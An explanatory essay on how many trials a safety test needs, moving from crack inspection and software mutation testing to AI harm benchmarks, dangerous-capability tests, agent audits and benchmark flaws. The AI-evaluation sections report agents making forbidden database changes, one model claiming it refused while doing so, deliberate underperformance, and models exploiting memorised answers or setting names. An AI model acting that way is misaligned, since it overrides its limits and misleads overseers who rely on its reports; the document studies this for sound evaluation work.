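| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A few successful detections are enough to show that a detector works at all, but showing that it rarely misses takes many more. For a single negative result to reduce the odds of a flaw by a factor of 100, the detector needs a sensitivity of about 99%, and demonstrating that requires testing it on at least 299 known flaws.

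Engineers have to choose the number of allowed misses before they start. If a team that misses one crack in the first 29 can try another 17 and pass with 45 out of 46, a procedure with a sensitivity of 90% will pass 7.2% of the time instead of 4.7%. If the team can instead repeat the 29-crack test until it passes, up to five times, the figure rises to 21%.

Good inspection procedures also often fail the test. A procedure with 95% sensitivity has only a 23% chance of finding all 29 cracks, and one with 99% sensitivity still fails a quarter of the time. Failing the test therefore does not show that the sensitivity is below 90%. Passing also does not mean there is a 95% probability that the sensitivity is above 90%, because that probability depends partly on what engineers knew about the procedure beforehand.

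An inspector who reported a crack in every specimen would miss none, so the test also needs specimens without cracks. The calculation applies only to the conditions of the test. Twenty-nine successes by an expert at a well-lit bench are much weaker evidence that a tired inspector would find cracks inside an aircraft wing.

### Planting bugs in software

Programmers usually test a program by running it on chosen inputs and checking the results. If all the tests pass, the program may be correct or the tests may be poor. Programmers often judge tests by how many lines of the program they run. But a test can run a line without checking what the line does, so running every line doesn't show that the tests would detect a mistake.

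*Mutation testing*, which the computer scientist Richard Lipton proposed in 1971, measures this directly. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with a small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Suppose a shop's program gives a discount on orders over $100, and the tool changes "over $100" to "$100 or more". Tests on orders of $50 and $200 will pass on both versions, but a test on an order of exactly $100 will fail on the changed copy, which shows that the tests can detect this mistake.

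The *mutation score* is the share of changed copies that fail at least one test, and it is an estimate of s for small mistakes of this kind. Programmers first have to exclude changes that don't affect what the program does, because no test could detect them. If a tool makes 200 copies, 10 of the changes have no effect, and the tests catch 152 of the other 190, the score is 152/190, or 80%. Identifying the changes that have no effect can be hard, especially in a large program.

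In a 1978 paper, Richard DeMillo, Lipton and Frederick Sayward defended the use of small changes by arguing that competent programmers write programs that are nearly correct, and that tests good enough to detect small mistakes usually detect more complicated ones too. This is plausible for many coding errors, but less so when a programmer has misunderstood what the program is for. If the shop had meant to give no discount on gift cards and nobody wrote that rule, there would be no such line for the tool to change.

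Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, had a related idea around 1970. Someone plants, or *seeds*, known bugs in a program, and testers then look for bugs without knowing which ones are planted. Suppose they find 15 of 20 seeded bugs, along with 30 native bugs that were there already. Their estimated sensitivity is 15/20, or 75%. If they also found 75% of the native bugs, the program originally had about

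30/0.75 = 40

native bugs, and about 10 remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and seeing what share of a later catch is marked.

Finding 15 of 20 seeded bugs gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. The program could therefore have started with 33 to 59 native bugs, leaving 3 to 29 still to find.

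Seeding can also support a claim that a program has no native bugs. Suppose testers search until they have found all 19 seeded bugs, and find no native bugs along the way. If the program had one native bug, and all 20 bugs were equally likely to be found last, the testers would have missed it only 1 time in 20.

Both calculations assume that seeded and native bugs are equally easy to find. People who plant bugs may choose simple mistakes, while the native bugs that have survived earlier testing are likely to be subtle. If testers find 75% of the seeded bugs but only 50% of the native ones, the 30 native bugs they found came from a total of 60, so 30 remain in the program, not 10.

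## How many quiet trials it takes: power and rare events

Inspectors who practise on cracked metal have a crack to find every time, but many other faults appear only occasionally. An AI model might give dangerous instructions in one conversation out of a thousand, and even a perfect detector stays silent if the fault doesn't occur during the test. Testers therefore also need to know how many quiet trials are enough to show that a fault is rare.

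### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For 520 trials, the bound is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The approximation is too high for small samples. With 30 trials it gives 10% instead of 9.5%, and with 5 trials it gives 60% instead of 45%.

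Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this *rule of three* to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* When some surgeons were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from new kinds of keyhole surgery, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with no deaths in 50 operations can claim only that the death rate is probably below about 6%.

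"Probably" needs the same care here as in the test on 29 cracks, because 95% confidence is not a 95% probability. (Some statisticians use 3.7/n, which comes from setting the chance of a clean record to 2.5%.)

An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be conservative can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose a new operation has caused no deaths in 50 patients, and the standard one has caused 20 deaths in 1,000. A patient who compares the new operation's upper bound of 6% with the standard one's estimate of 2% will choose the standard one, though nothing in these records suggests it is safer. The paper recommends using prior information instead. If experience with similar operations suggests a death rate of 1% and deserves as much weight as data from 100 patients, the combined estimate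 for the new operation is 1 death in 150 patients, or about 0.7%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that summing several bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose testers try 520 prompts in each of ten categories of harm and see no harmful output. Together, the results limit the sum of the ten rates to about 0.58%, almost the same as the bound for one category. Adding the ten separate bounds gives 5.7%, but if the rates added up to that much, the chance of ten clean results would be about one in ten trillion.

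The rule also assumes that the tester notices every event. If a grader catches only a fraction s of the harmful outputs, the chance of a report in each trial is ps, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(ns).

With 520 clean trials and a grader sensitivity of s = 0.5, the bound doubles to 1.15%. Testers can estimate s by giving the grader known harmful outputs. If it catches 29 out of 29, its sensitivity is probably at least 90%, which makes the bound 0.64%. This bound combines two claims that each have 95% confidence, so its guaranteed confidence is only 90%. If there is more than a 5% chance that the grader detects nothing, no number of clean trials will give a 95% bound.

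### What a clean benchmark shows

A model that produces a harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of producing none on 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. Kaur calculated this chance for several harm rates and test sizes.

| Harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
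| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Even a small rate can produce many harms when a model has many users. If a model answers a million similar requests, a rate just under the 0.57% bound would produce about 5,700 harmful outputs.

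Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 clean prompts lower the odds that the tested model is the worse one by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. A regulator whose cost-based threshold requires a hundredfold reduction would need 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

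These figures are correct, but two of Kaur's conclusions need qualifying. One is that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. As Kaur acknowledges later, both results favour the safer model at this rate, so the comparison doesn't show that a clean result can outweigh a failure. The worse model should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts and the safer one two or three, so seeing only one is reassuring. The two results favour different models, with the clean run as the stronger evidence, only at harm rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

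A test of up to 100,000 prompts with no harmful responses cannot halve the odds that a model causes a harm once in 100,000 prompts if the alternative is a model that causes the same harm half as often. If the alternative is a model that never causes it, 100,000 clean prompts lower those odds by a factor of 2.7. With that alternative, a test of this size fails to halve the odds only for harms rarer than about 1 in 144,000 prompts.

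Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than showing that a single model is fairly safe. Kaur calculates that developers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. This chance is called the test's *power*, and it depends on the number of prompts and the size of the drop. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power to detect the same drop is only 23%.

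The bound also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two public benchmarks to about 9,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. But most of those people were not trying to cause harm, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

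Readers often cannot calculate even the basic bound. In nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials.

### Prompts that succeed or fail together

Benchmark authors often write a few templates and produce many versions of each. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each additional version provides less information than a new template would. Survey statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size,

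n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of versions of each template and ρ is the correlation between their results.

Suppose 520 prompts come from 20 templates with 26 versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective sample size is 149, which would raise the bound from 0.57% to 2%. Kaur warns that using this number in the rule of three is only an approximation, and here it is too pessimistic. Under a fuller model, in which each template has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution, the bound is 1.2%. If all versions of a template always succeeded or failed together, there would effectively be only 20 trials, and the bound would be 14%.

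Repeating the same prompt raises a similar problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examines how training a model on bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Before that training, the model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts, 50 for each of eight questions. This limits the average rate of misaligned answers to those eight questions to about 0.75%. But eight questions are a small sample for estimating how many others would lead to misaligned answers. Even if 50 attempts were certain to reveal any question that does, up to 31% of similar questions could do so. Nadaf therefore treats each prompt, not each answer, as the unit for statistical tests.

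Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The company tried 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response. But users receive individual responses, and the rate of harm per response can't be calculated because the report doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

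In an adaptive attack, a tester chooses each prompt after reading the previous answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial would have to start over with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first. If five independent campaigns all fail, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that such a campaign would succeed less than 45% of the time. A longer campaign is more likely to find a weakness if there is one, so additional prompts increase the sensitivity of each trial instead of the number of trials.

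### Concluding that a capability is absent

Testers can also set a threshold first and then work out how many trials they need to show that a model falls below it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do this in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They assume that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at least as often as the threshold rate, and reject this assumption only if there are too few successes for it to be plausible. At a threshold of 5%, this takes 59 trials with no successes or 93 with at most one. Inspectors need the same numbers to show that they miss fewer than 5% of cracks. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that several widely cited evaluations were too small to support the thresholds implied by the policy claims based on them.

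Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose testers want a 93% chance of showing that a model is below the 5% threshold when its true success rate is 1%. A fixed test needs 153 trials with at most three successes. A sequential test updates the likelihood ratio between the two rates after every trial, and can stop after 71 failures in a row. Each success cancels the evidence from about 39 failures. They say that sequential testing can save up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent. As with the crack tests, testers must fix the stopping rule in advance.

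Testing many capabilities creates more chances for a mistake. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten independent capabilities, and the testers accept a 5% risk of error on each, they have a 40% chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by ten, which raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 59 to 104.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. The warning concerns tests that start by assuming that the AI does not help people cause harm, because a strict correction makes the starting assumption harder to reject. When a test starts by assuming danger, the same correction protects the public by making it harder to conclude that the AI is safe, so the warning does not contradict the advice to use strict corrections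 in that case.

### One clean run of an AI agent

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can do irreversible damage. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks in a simulated business database and repeated every task at least eight times. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state to check for changes the agent shouldn't have made.

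Khurdi reports in the abstract that a single audit misses the damage 84% of the time. That figure describes one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on one task, in which the agent was supposed to stop until a board approved a change. The model did damage in 5 of 32 runs, and the other 27 looked clean. The 95% confidence interval for its damage rate is 5% to 33%, so a single run could miss the damage 67% to 95% of the time. Khurdi had decided in advance to treat the results for this model as exploratory.

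The study's main figure is 80%, an average over 13 model-task combinations that had produced damage. These involved models Khurdi had used while developing the tasks. In three models held back for a later check, the average was 57.5% over five combinations, fewer than the eight Khurdi's plan required. Giving more weight to combinations with more damaging runs lowers the figure to 49.4%.

These percentages don't estimate how often an audit would miss damage in ordinary use. Khurdi wrote most of the tasks to produce damage some of the time, because tasks that always or never cause it are useless for studying variation. The averages also leave out any combination that did no damage in the runs Khurdi counted. An agent that does damage in 5% of runs has a 66% chance of getting through eight runs without any, and a single audit would nearly always miss the damage.

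Khurdi calculates that an auditor would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing Opus 4.6 do damage on the approval task, assuming the true rate is the observed 16%. If the true rate is at the bottom of the confidence interval, an auditor who did 18 runs would miss the damage 38% of the time, and would need about 55 runs for the same 95% chance.

The auditor also has to recognise the damage. In the seven sets of results that Khurdi compares, the sandbox's own checks passed 19 of the 39 damaging runs on this task, because they tested only whether the agent had reopened an incident and left the restricted change at the right stage. With checks that catch about 51% of damaging runs, the auditor would need 36 runs instead of 18. One version of Meta's Llama model made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while stating that it had refused, so an auditor who read only its answers would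 have counted those 12 runs as safe.

### Could AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

Some dangers depend on what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. The 77 people in the AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the rest of the internet, while the other 76 could use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, both groups worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

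The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The results count against an increase of 21.6 percentage points, since a rough calculation from the published counts puts the largest plausible increase at about 7 points. But they do not rule out the 2.15-fold increase the trial was designed to detect.

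Hong and colleagues also recalculated the power using the internet group's actual success rate. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. An 80% chance of detecting doubled odds would have required roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

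The individual tasks produced more successes, so they are more informative. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked, but the steps were not independent, because each one required completing the earlier ones.

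After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase, but it does not rule out a doubling, and a modest benefit fits the data better than none.

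The trial had no third group given help known to work, such as an expert tutor. If tutored novices had done much better than the other two groups, that would have shown that the trial could detect useful help. If even they had rarely finished, the similar results in the other two groups would have meant very little.

The results also apply only to the models available between June and August 2025 and to novices with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues say their findings may not be an appropriate worst-case estimate, and AI models have improved a great deal since the study.

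### Showing that an effect is small

To support a claim of safety, researchers need to show that any effect is too small to matter. In *equivalence testing*, they choose the smallest effect that would matter before they run the study, then test whether the data rule out anything that large. The standard method is two one-sided tests, one against the limit in each direction. With the usual 5% error rate, a study passes both if its entire 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. For an AI model that might help people cause harm, only the upper limit matters.

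Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing for studies that find no significant difference. They also recommend recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. By that standard, the trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough and passed, because its interval ended at 2.62, below 5. It would fail if the smallest effect of concern were a doubling, because even a 90% interval would end at about 2.2.

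The choice of limit therefore matters as much as the data, and a company could pass almost any model by setting a generous limit. The meaning of a ratio can also depend heavily on the starting rate. A fivefold increase would raise a success rate of 6.6% to 33%, but a rate of one in a million only to five in a million.

The ratio of success rates is undefined when nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the increase as infinite and say that it calls for the highest level of scrutiny. But suppose that only one person had succeeded in a trial the size of Hong's. Even if AI made no difference, that person would have had a 50% chance of being in the AI group. One success there would be a good reason to investigate, but it would be weak evidence that AI had enabled something people couldn't do without it.

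Researchers sometimes try to interpret a non-significant result by calculating the study's power to detect the effect it observed. This adds nothing to the p-value. Let z be the observed effect divided by its standard error. In a one-sided test, the result is significant if z is greater than 1.645. If the true effect were exactly the observed one, the results of repeated studies would vary around z with a standard deviation of 1, so the power would be

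P(Z > 1.645 − z),

where Z is a standard normal variable. This depends only on z, which also determines the p-value. A result exactly on the borderline always has an observed power of 50%, and every non-significant result has less. For the main measure in Hong's trial it would be about 2%, because the observed effect went in the wrong direction.

Hong and colleagues' power calculation is informative because they took only the baseline success rate from their results and chose the effect sizes, doubled and tripled odds, without reference to the difference they had observed.

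### Passing the positive control with too little data

A study can pass a positive control for one effect and still be far too small to detect another. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, Zhang and Yao (2026) examined recordings of electrical brain activity from 31 people listening to short pieces of music, to find out whether each person's brain activity varied with their ratings of the music.

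As a positive control, the researchers tested whether the recordings could predict the order in which a listener had heard the pieces. This should be possible because alertness and the electrodes' contact with the scalp change during a session. The control succeeded for 29 of the 31 listeners. The researchers then ran 248 tests for a connection with the ratings, eight for each listener. Nine were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12 expected by chance.

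This looks like convincing evidence that there was no connection. Removing the electrical noise caused by eye movements makes it look even more convincing, because doing so raised the number of listeners who passed the control from 26 to 29 and lowered the number of significant connections from 13 to 9.

But each listener had rated only about 30 pieces. Zhang and Yao ran simulations with connections of known strength and found that a correlation of 0.40, which is fairly strong, would have been significant only 13% of the time (their table gives 10%). They would have needed 314 ratings from each person to detect it 80% of the time. They therefore do not treat the result as evidence that individual listeners have no such connection.

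The control succeeded with so few ratings because the change over a session was much easier to detect. Its average correlation was 0.57, while chance alone would have produced a negative correlation. Zhang and Yao also used a different set of recordings to measure how much data it takes to detect a subtler effect that is known to exist, the brain's response to a simple tone. With about 240 tones per person, they detected the response in 72 of 75 people. With 30 tones, they detected it in only 53%, though presumably every listener had heard the tones.

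## When an AI model's failure on a test shows inability

Running more trials makes bad luck a less likely explanation for a model's failure, but it doesn't fix a problem that affects every trial in the same way. A model that has no way to run code, for example, will fail a hacking task however many times it tries. Before testers conclude that a model can't do something, they have to rule out the other reasons it might have failed.

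### Six reasons for failure

In a dangerous-capability test, a model attempts a task such as exploiting a security flaw or finding the mistake in a virology protocol, and a grader marks the result. The detector is the whole procedure, including the instructions, tools and grader, and it gives a positive result when the model succeeds. A model without the ability will usually fail, but a model that has it may also fail because it refuses or does badly on purpose. The testers may also cause the failure by eliciting the ability poorly (for example, with vague prompts or too little time), leaving out a tool the model needs, or setting a task that nobody could pass.

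| Reason for failure | Check that would expose it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task or grader | Give the grader a reference solution; ask a person to do the task from the same instructions | The grader may reject other correct solutions |
| Missing tools or memory | Ask a person or a capable model to do the task through the same interface | People bring their own memory |
| Refusal | Test a version of the model without refusals | Removing refusals may change other abilities |
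| Weak elicitation | Use the same prompts on a reference model known to have the capability; train the tested model further on the task | The reference model may be easier to prompt |
| Deliberate underperformance | Train the model further on the task | Training may teach the ability instead of revealing it |
| Inability | None: the model still fails after the other checks | A cause that nobody thought of |

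A test can be poor even if each problem is fairly unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capable model has a 90% chance of getting a sound task, an 80% chance of not refusing, a 70% chance of getting adequate prompts and tools, and a 95% chance of trying its best. If these are independent, it passes only 48% of the time, and a failure lowers the probability that a model is capable only from 20% to 12%. If checks raised all four chances to 98%, a capable model would pass 92% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability from 20% to 1.9%.

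### Refusals that look like inability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may show only that the training worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's most capable public model, describes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon might lack. Astra scored 63%, below the warning threshold of 80% set from experts' answers, but it had refused many questions or answered them only in part. Counting those responses as correct raised the score to 90%.

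The two scores differ by 16 of the 60 questions. Leaving those questions out, instead of counting them as right or wrong, gives a score of about 86%. Whether Astra exceeds the threshold therefore depends on how the testers treat refusals. OpenAI counts them as correct to avoid underestimating its models. Partly for this reason, it treats Astra as able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

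Counting refusals as successes gives only an upper limit on the model's ability. Testing a *helpful-only* version of the model, which does not refuse, is a better check. OpenAI used one in its tests for a more serious capability, helping experts to create new biological threats. In one test, the model had to predict unpublished measurements of how coronaviruses enter cells. The standard version scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75, so refusals explain very little of the shortfall. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The standard model refused to run a harmful influence campaign, so its result did not show whether it could. The helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to run one by itself.

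A helpful-only model can still fail for reasons other than inability. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Only one would, but the instructions didn't specify how many. Both versions of Astra scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If the score is the share of correct answers, a model that picked one candidate at random would get about 20%, so zero is poor evidence that Astra knows less biology than Sol. Astra may have kept naming several candidates, or none. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number of binders from a setting whose name included "single_true".

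### Broken tasks in two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. OpenAI uses coding scores partly to decide whether its models are safe to release. Each problem comes from a bug in open-source software that programmers have already fixed. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The original fix serves as a reference solution, and three engineers reviewed every problem before publication.

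Even so, many of the problems were unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the description left out. For example, one set of tests accepted only a repair containing a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features not requested in the description.

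A competent person working only from the description could have revealed these flaws by writing a correct repair that the tests rejected. A reference solution would pass despite them, because programmers had written the tests to fit it.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its model often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the full set. The 82 flawed problems it found make up 16.4% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, even a perfect programmer could score only about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so their remaining failures may have been weak evidence of inability. But some models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every model in a separate check could recall details of some problems or their original fixes.

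OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter first flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The unflagged tasks did not get the same detailed review, so some of them may be broken too.

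The best score was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks they considered broken. Some of these tasks have such weak tests that an incomplete repair can pass. Only about 69 tasks had weak tests as the engineers' most common label, though, so models probably also guessed or remembered some of the hidden requirements, unless the engineers were too strict.

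OpenAI was criticising benchmarks that it had published or recommended, which makes its findings more believable. But it also benefits if people blame the tests for its models' failures. Its first audit covered only problems that its own model had trouble with, which made it useful for finding unfair failures but poorly suited to finding undeserved passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

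Broken tasks are particularly dangerous when developers use a fixed threshold. If 30% of the tasks in a test are impossible, no model can reach a threshold of 75%, so the test cannot flag any model, however capable. Graders can impose a similar limit. While testing Astra on a security benchmark, OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably tell which fault in the code an attack had exploited, so it added an AI agent to check this.

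### One model with two harnesses

A sound task can still give a misleading result if the software around the model hinders it. This software, called a *harness*, passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort.

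| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the games had measured a dangerous capability with a threshold of 80%, Astra would have looked safe with the Standard harness and dangerous with the adapter at every level of reasoning effort. Changing the harness also affected Astra's score more than changing the effort. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

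OpenAI had investigated the cause two months earlier, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra also showed a large effect.

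ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public before releasing the benchmark, and people can solve all of the games. This showed that the games were not broken, but not that the harness suited the models, because people remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare models from different companies, and says that a future human-level AI should be able to solve the games with it. Using it for comparison is reasonable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits making this comparison in its own coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%.

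Someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the harness that works best, whether or not it is fair to other companies. The adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. A safety test should therefore use the best harness that a capable attacker could build, because failure with a simpler one is weak evidence that the model is unable to do the task.

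### Success rates on a reference model

Testers may not know in advance which part of their procedure is faulty. Kaur argues that they should therefore run the whole procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. The reference model's success rate on this positive control estimates the sensitivity, s. Kaur holds that a failure by the tested model "cannot be weighed at all" without this control.

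Evaluators can find some faults in a test without trying it on a capable model. OpenAI found a fault in the ARC-AGI-3 harness by reading the model's attempts, and engineers found broken coding tasks by comparing the tests with the task descriptions. But both discoveries showed only that a test was poor, and it is harder to show that a test works without a capable model to try it on.

The reference model's success rate would be easy to report. If the reference model succeeds in 19 of 20 runs, a single failure by a tested model lowers a 20% prior probability that the tested model is capable to about 1%. If the reference model succeeds in only 8 of 20, the same failure lowers it to 13%. Both figures treat the observed rate as the true success rate of a capable model and assume that an incapable model never passes. However, the twenty runs cover only one model, and another capable model might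 need different prompts.

Kaur also asks developers to report the false-alarm rate, since models without the capability might pass by guessing, remembering the answer or having a lenient grader. If developers can't measure this rate, they can use an upper limit, which gives a cautious estimate of how strongly a failure indicates inability.

Kaur writes that laboratories often build reference models but "almost none report the resulting rate". Kaur gives no count to support this. Kaur's review of nine safety documents did not look for such rates, and it covered only documents from 2023 to May 2025.

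Kaur's complaint applies to how OpenAI reports Astra's biological tests. For the most serious capability, OpenAI compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and with thresholds based largely on expert judgement. For three of the four tests, that judgement included a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI does not describe how a model known to have the capability scores, so readers can't tell whether such a model would reach the thresholds. OpenAI calls its approach preliminary and says thresholds for those three tests are difficult to set.

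This gap matters more as models get closer to the threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not yet help make novel chemical or biological weapons to the degree described in its threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A developer that uncertain would benefit from knowing whether the tests detect a capable model 50% or 95% of the time.

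Comparisons with earlier models provide some evidence that a test can detect differences in ability. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. By the FDA's reasoning about drug trials, a clear difference shows that the tests can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but not that they can detect a capability beyond the level of both.

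### When no model is known to have the capability

A developer who wants to know whether its new model is the first with some capability can't borrow a reference model, because there may not be one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what can go wrong. They place capabilities on a single scale of danger and assume that tests never rate a model above its true level, y_t. Let r(y) be the rate at which the tests detect ability at level y. The chance that they find nothing above a threshold y* is then

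exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from y* to y_t.

If r has the constant value k, this is e^(−k(y_t − y*)). With k = 1, a model that is 0.1 units above the threshold has a 90% chance of escaping detection, and the chance falls to 5% only when the model is 3 units above it. Tests therefore tend to detect a dangerous capability some time after a model first acquires it. Developers could reduce the delay by adding tests just above the threshold, but they have no models at that level to try them on. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that estimating r is difficult in such a new field.

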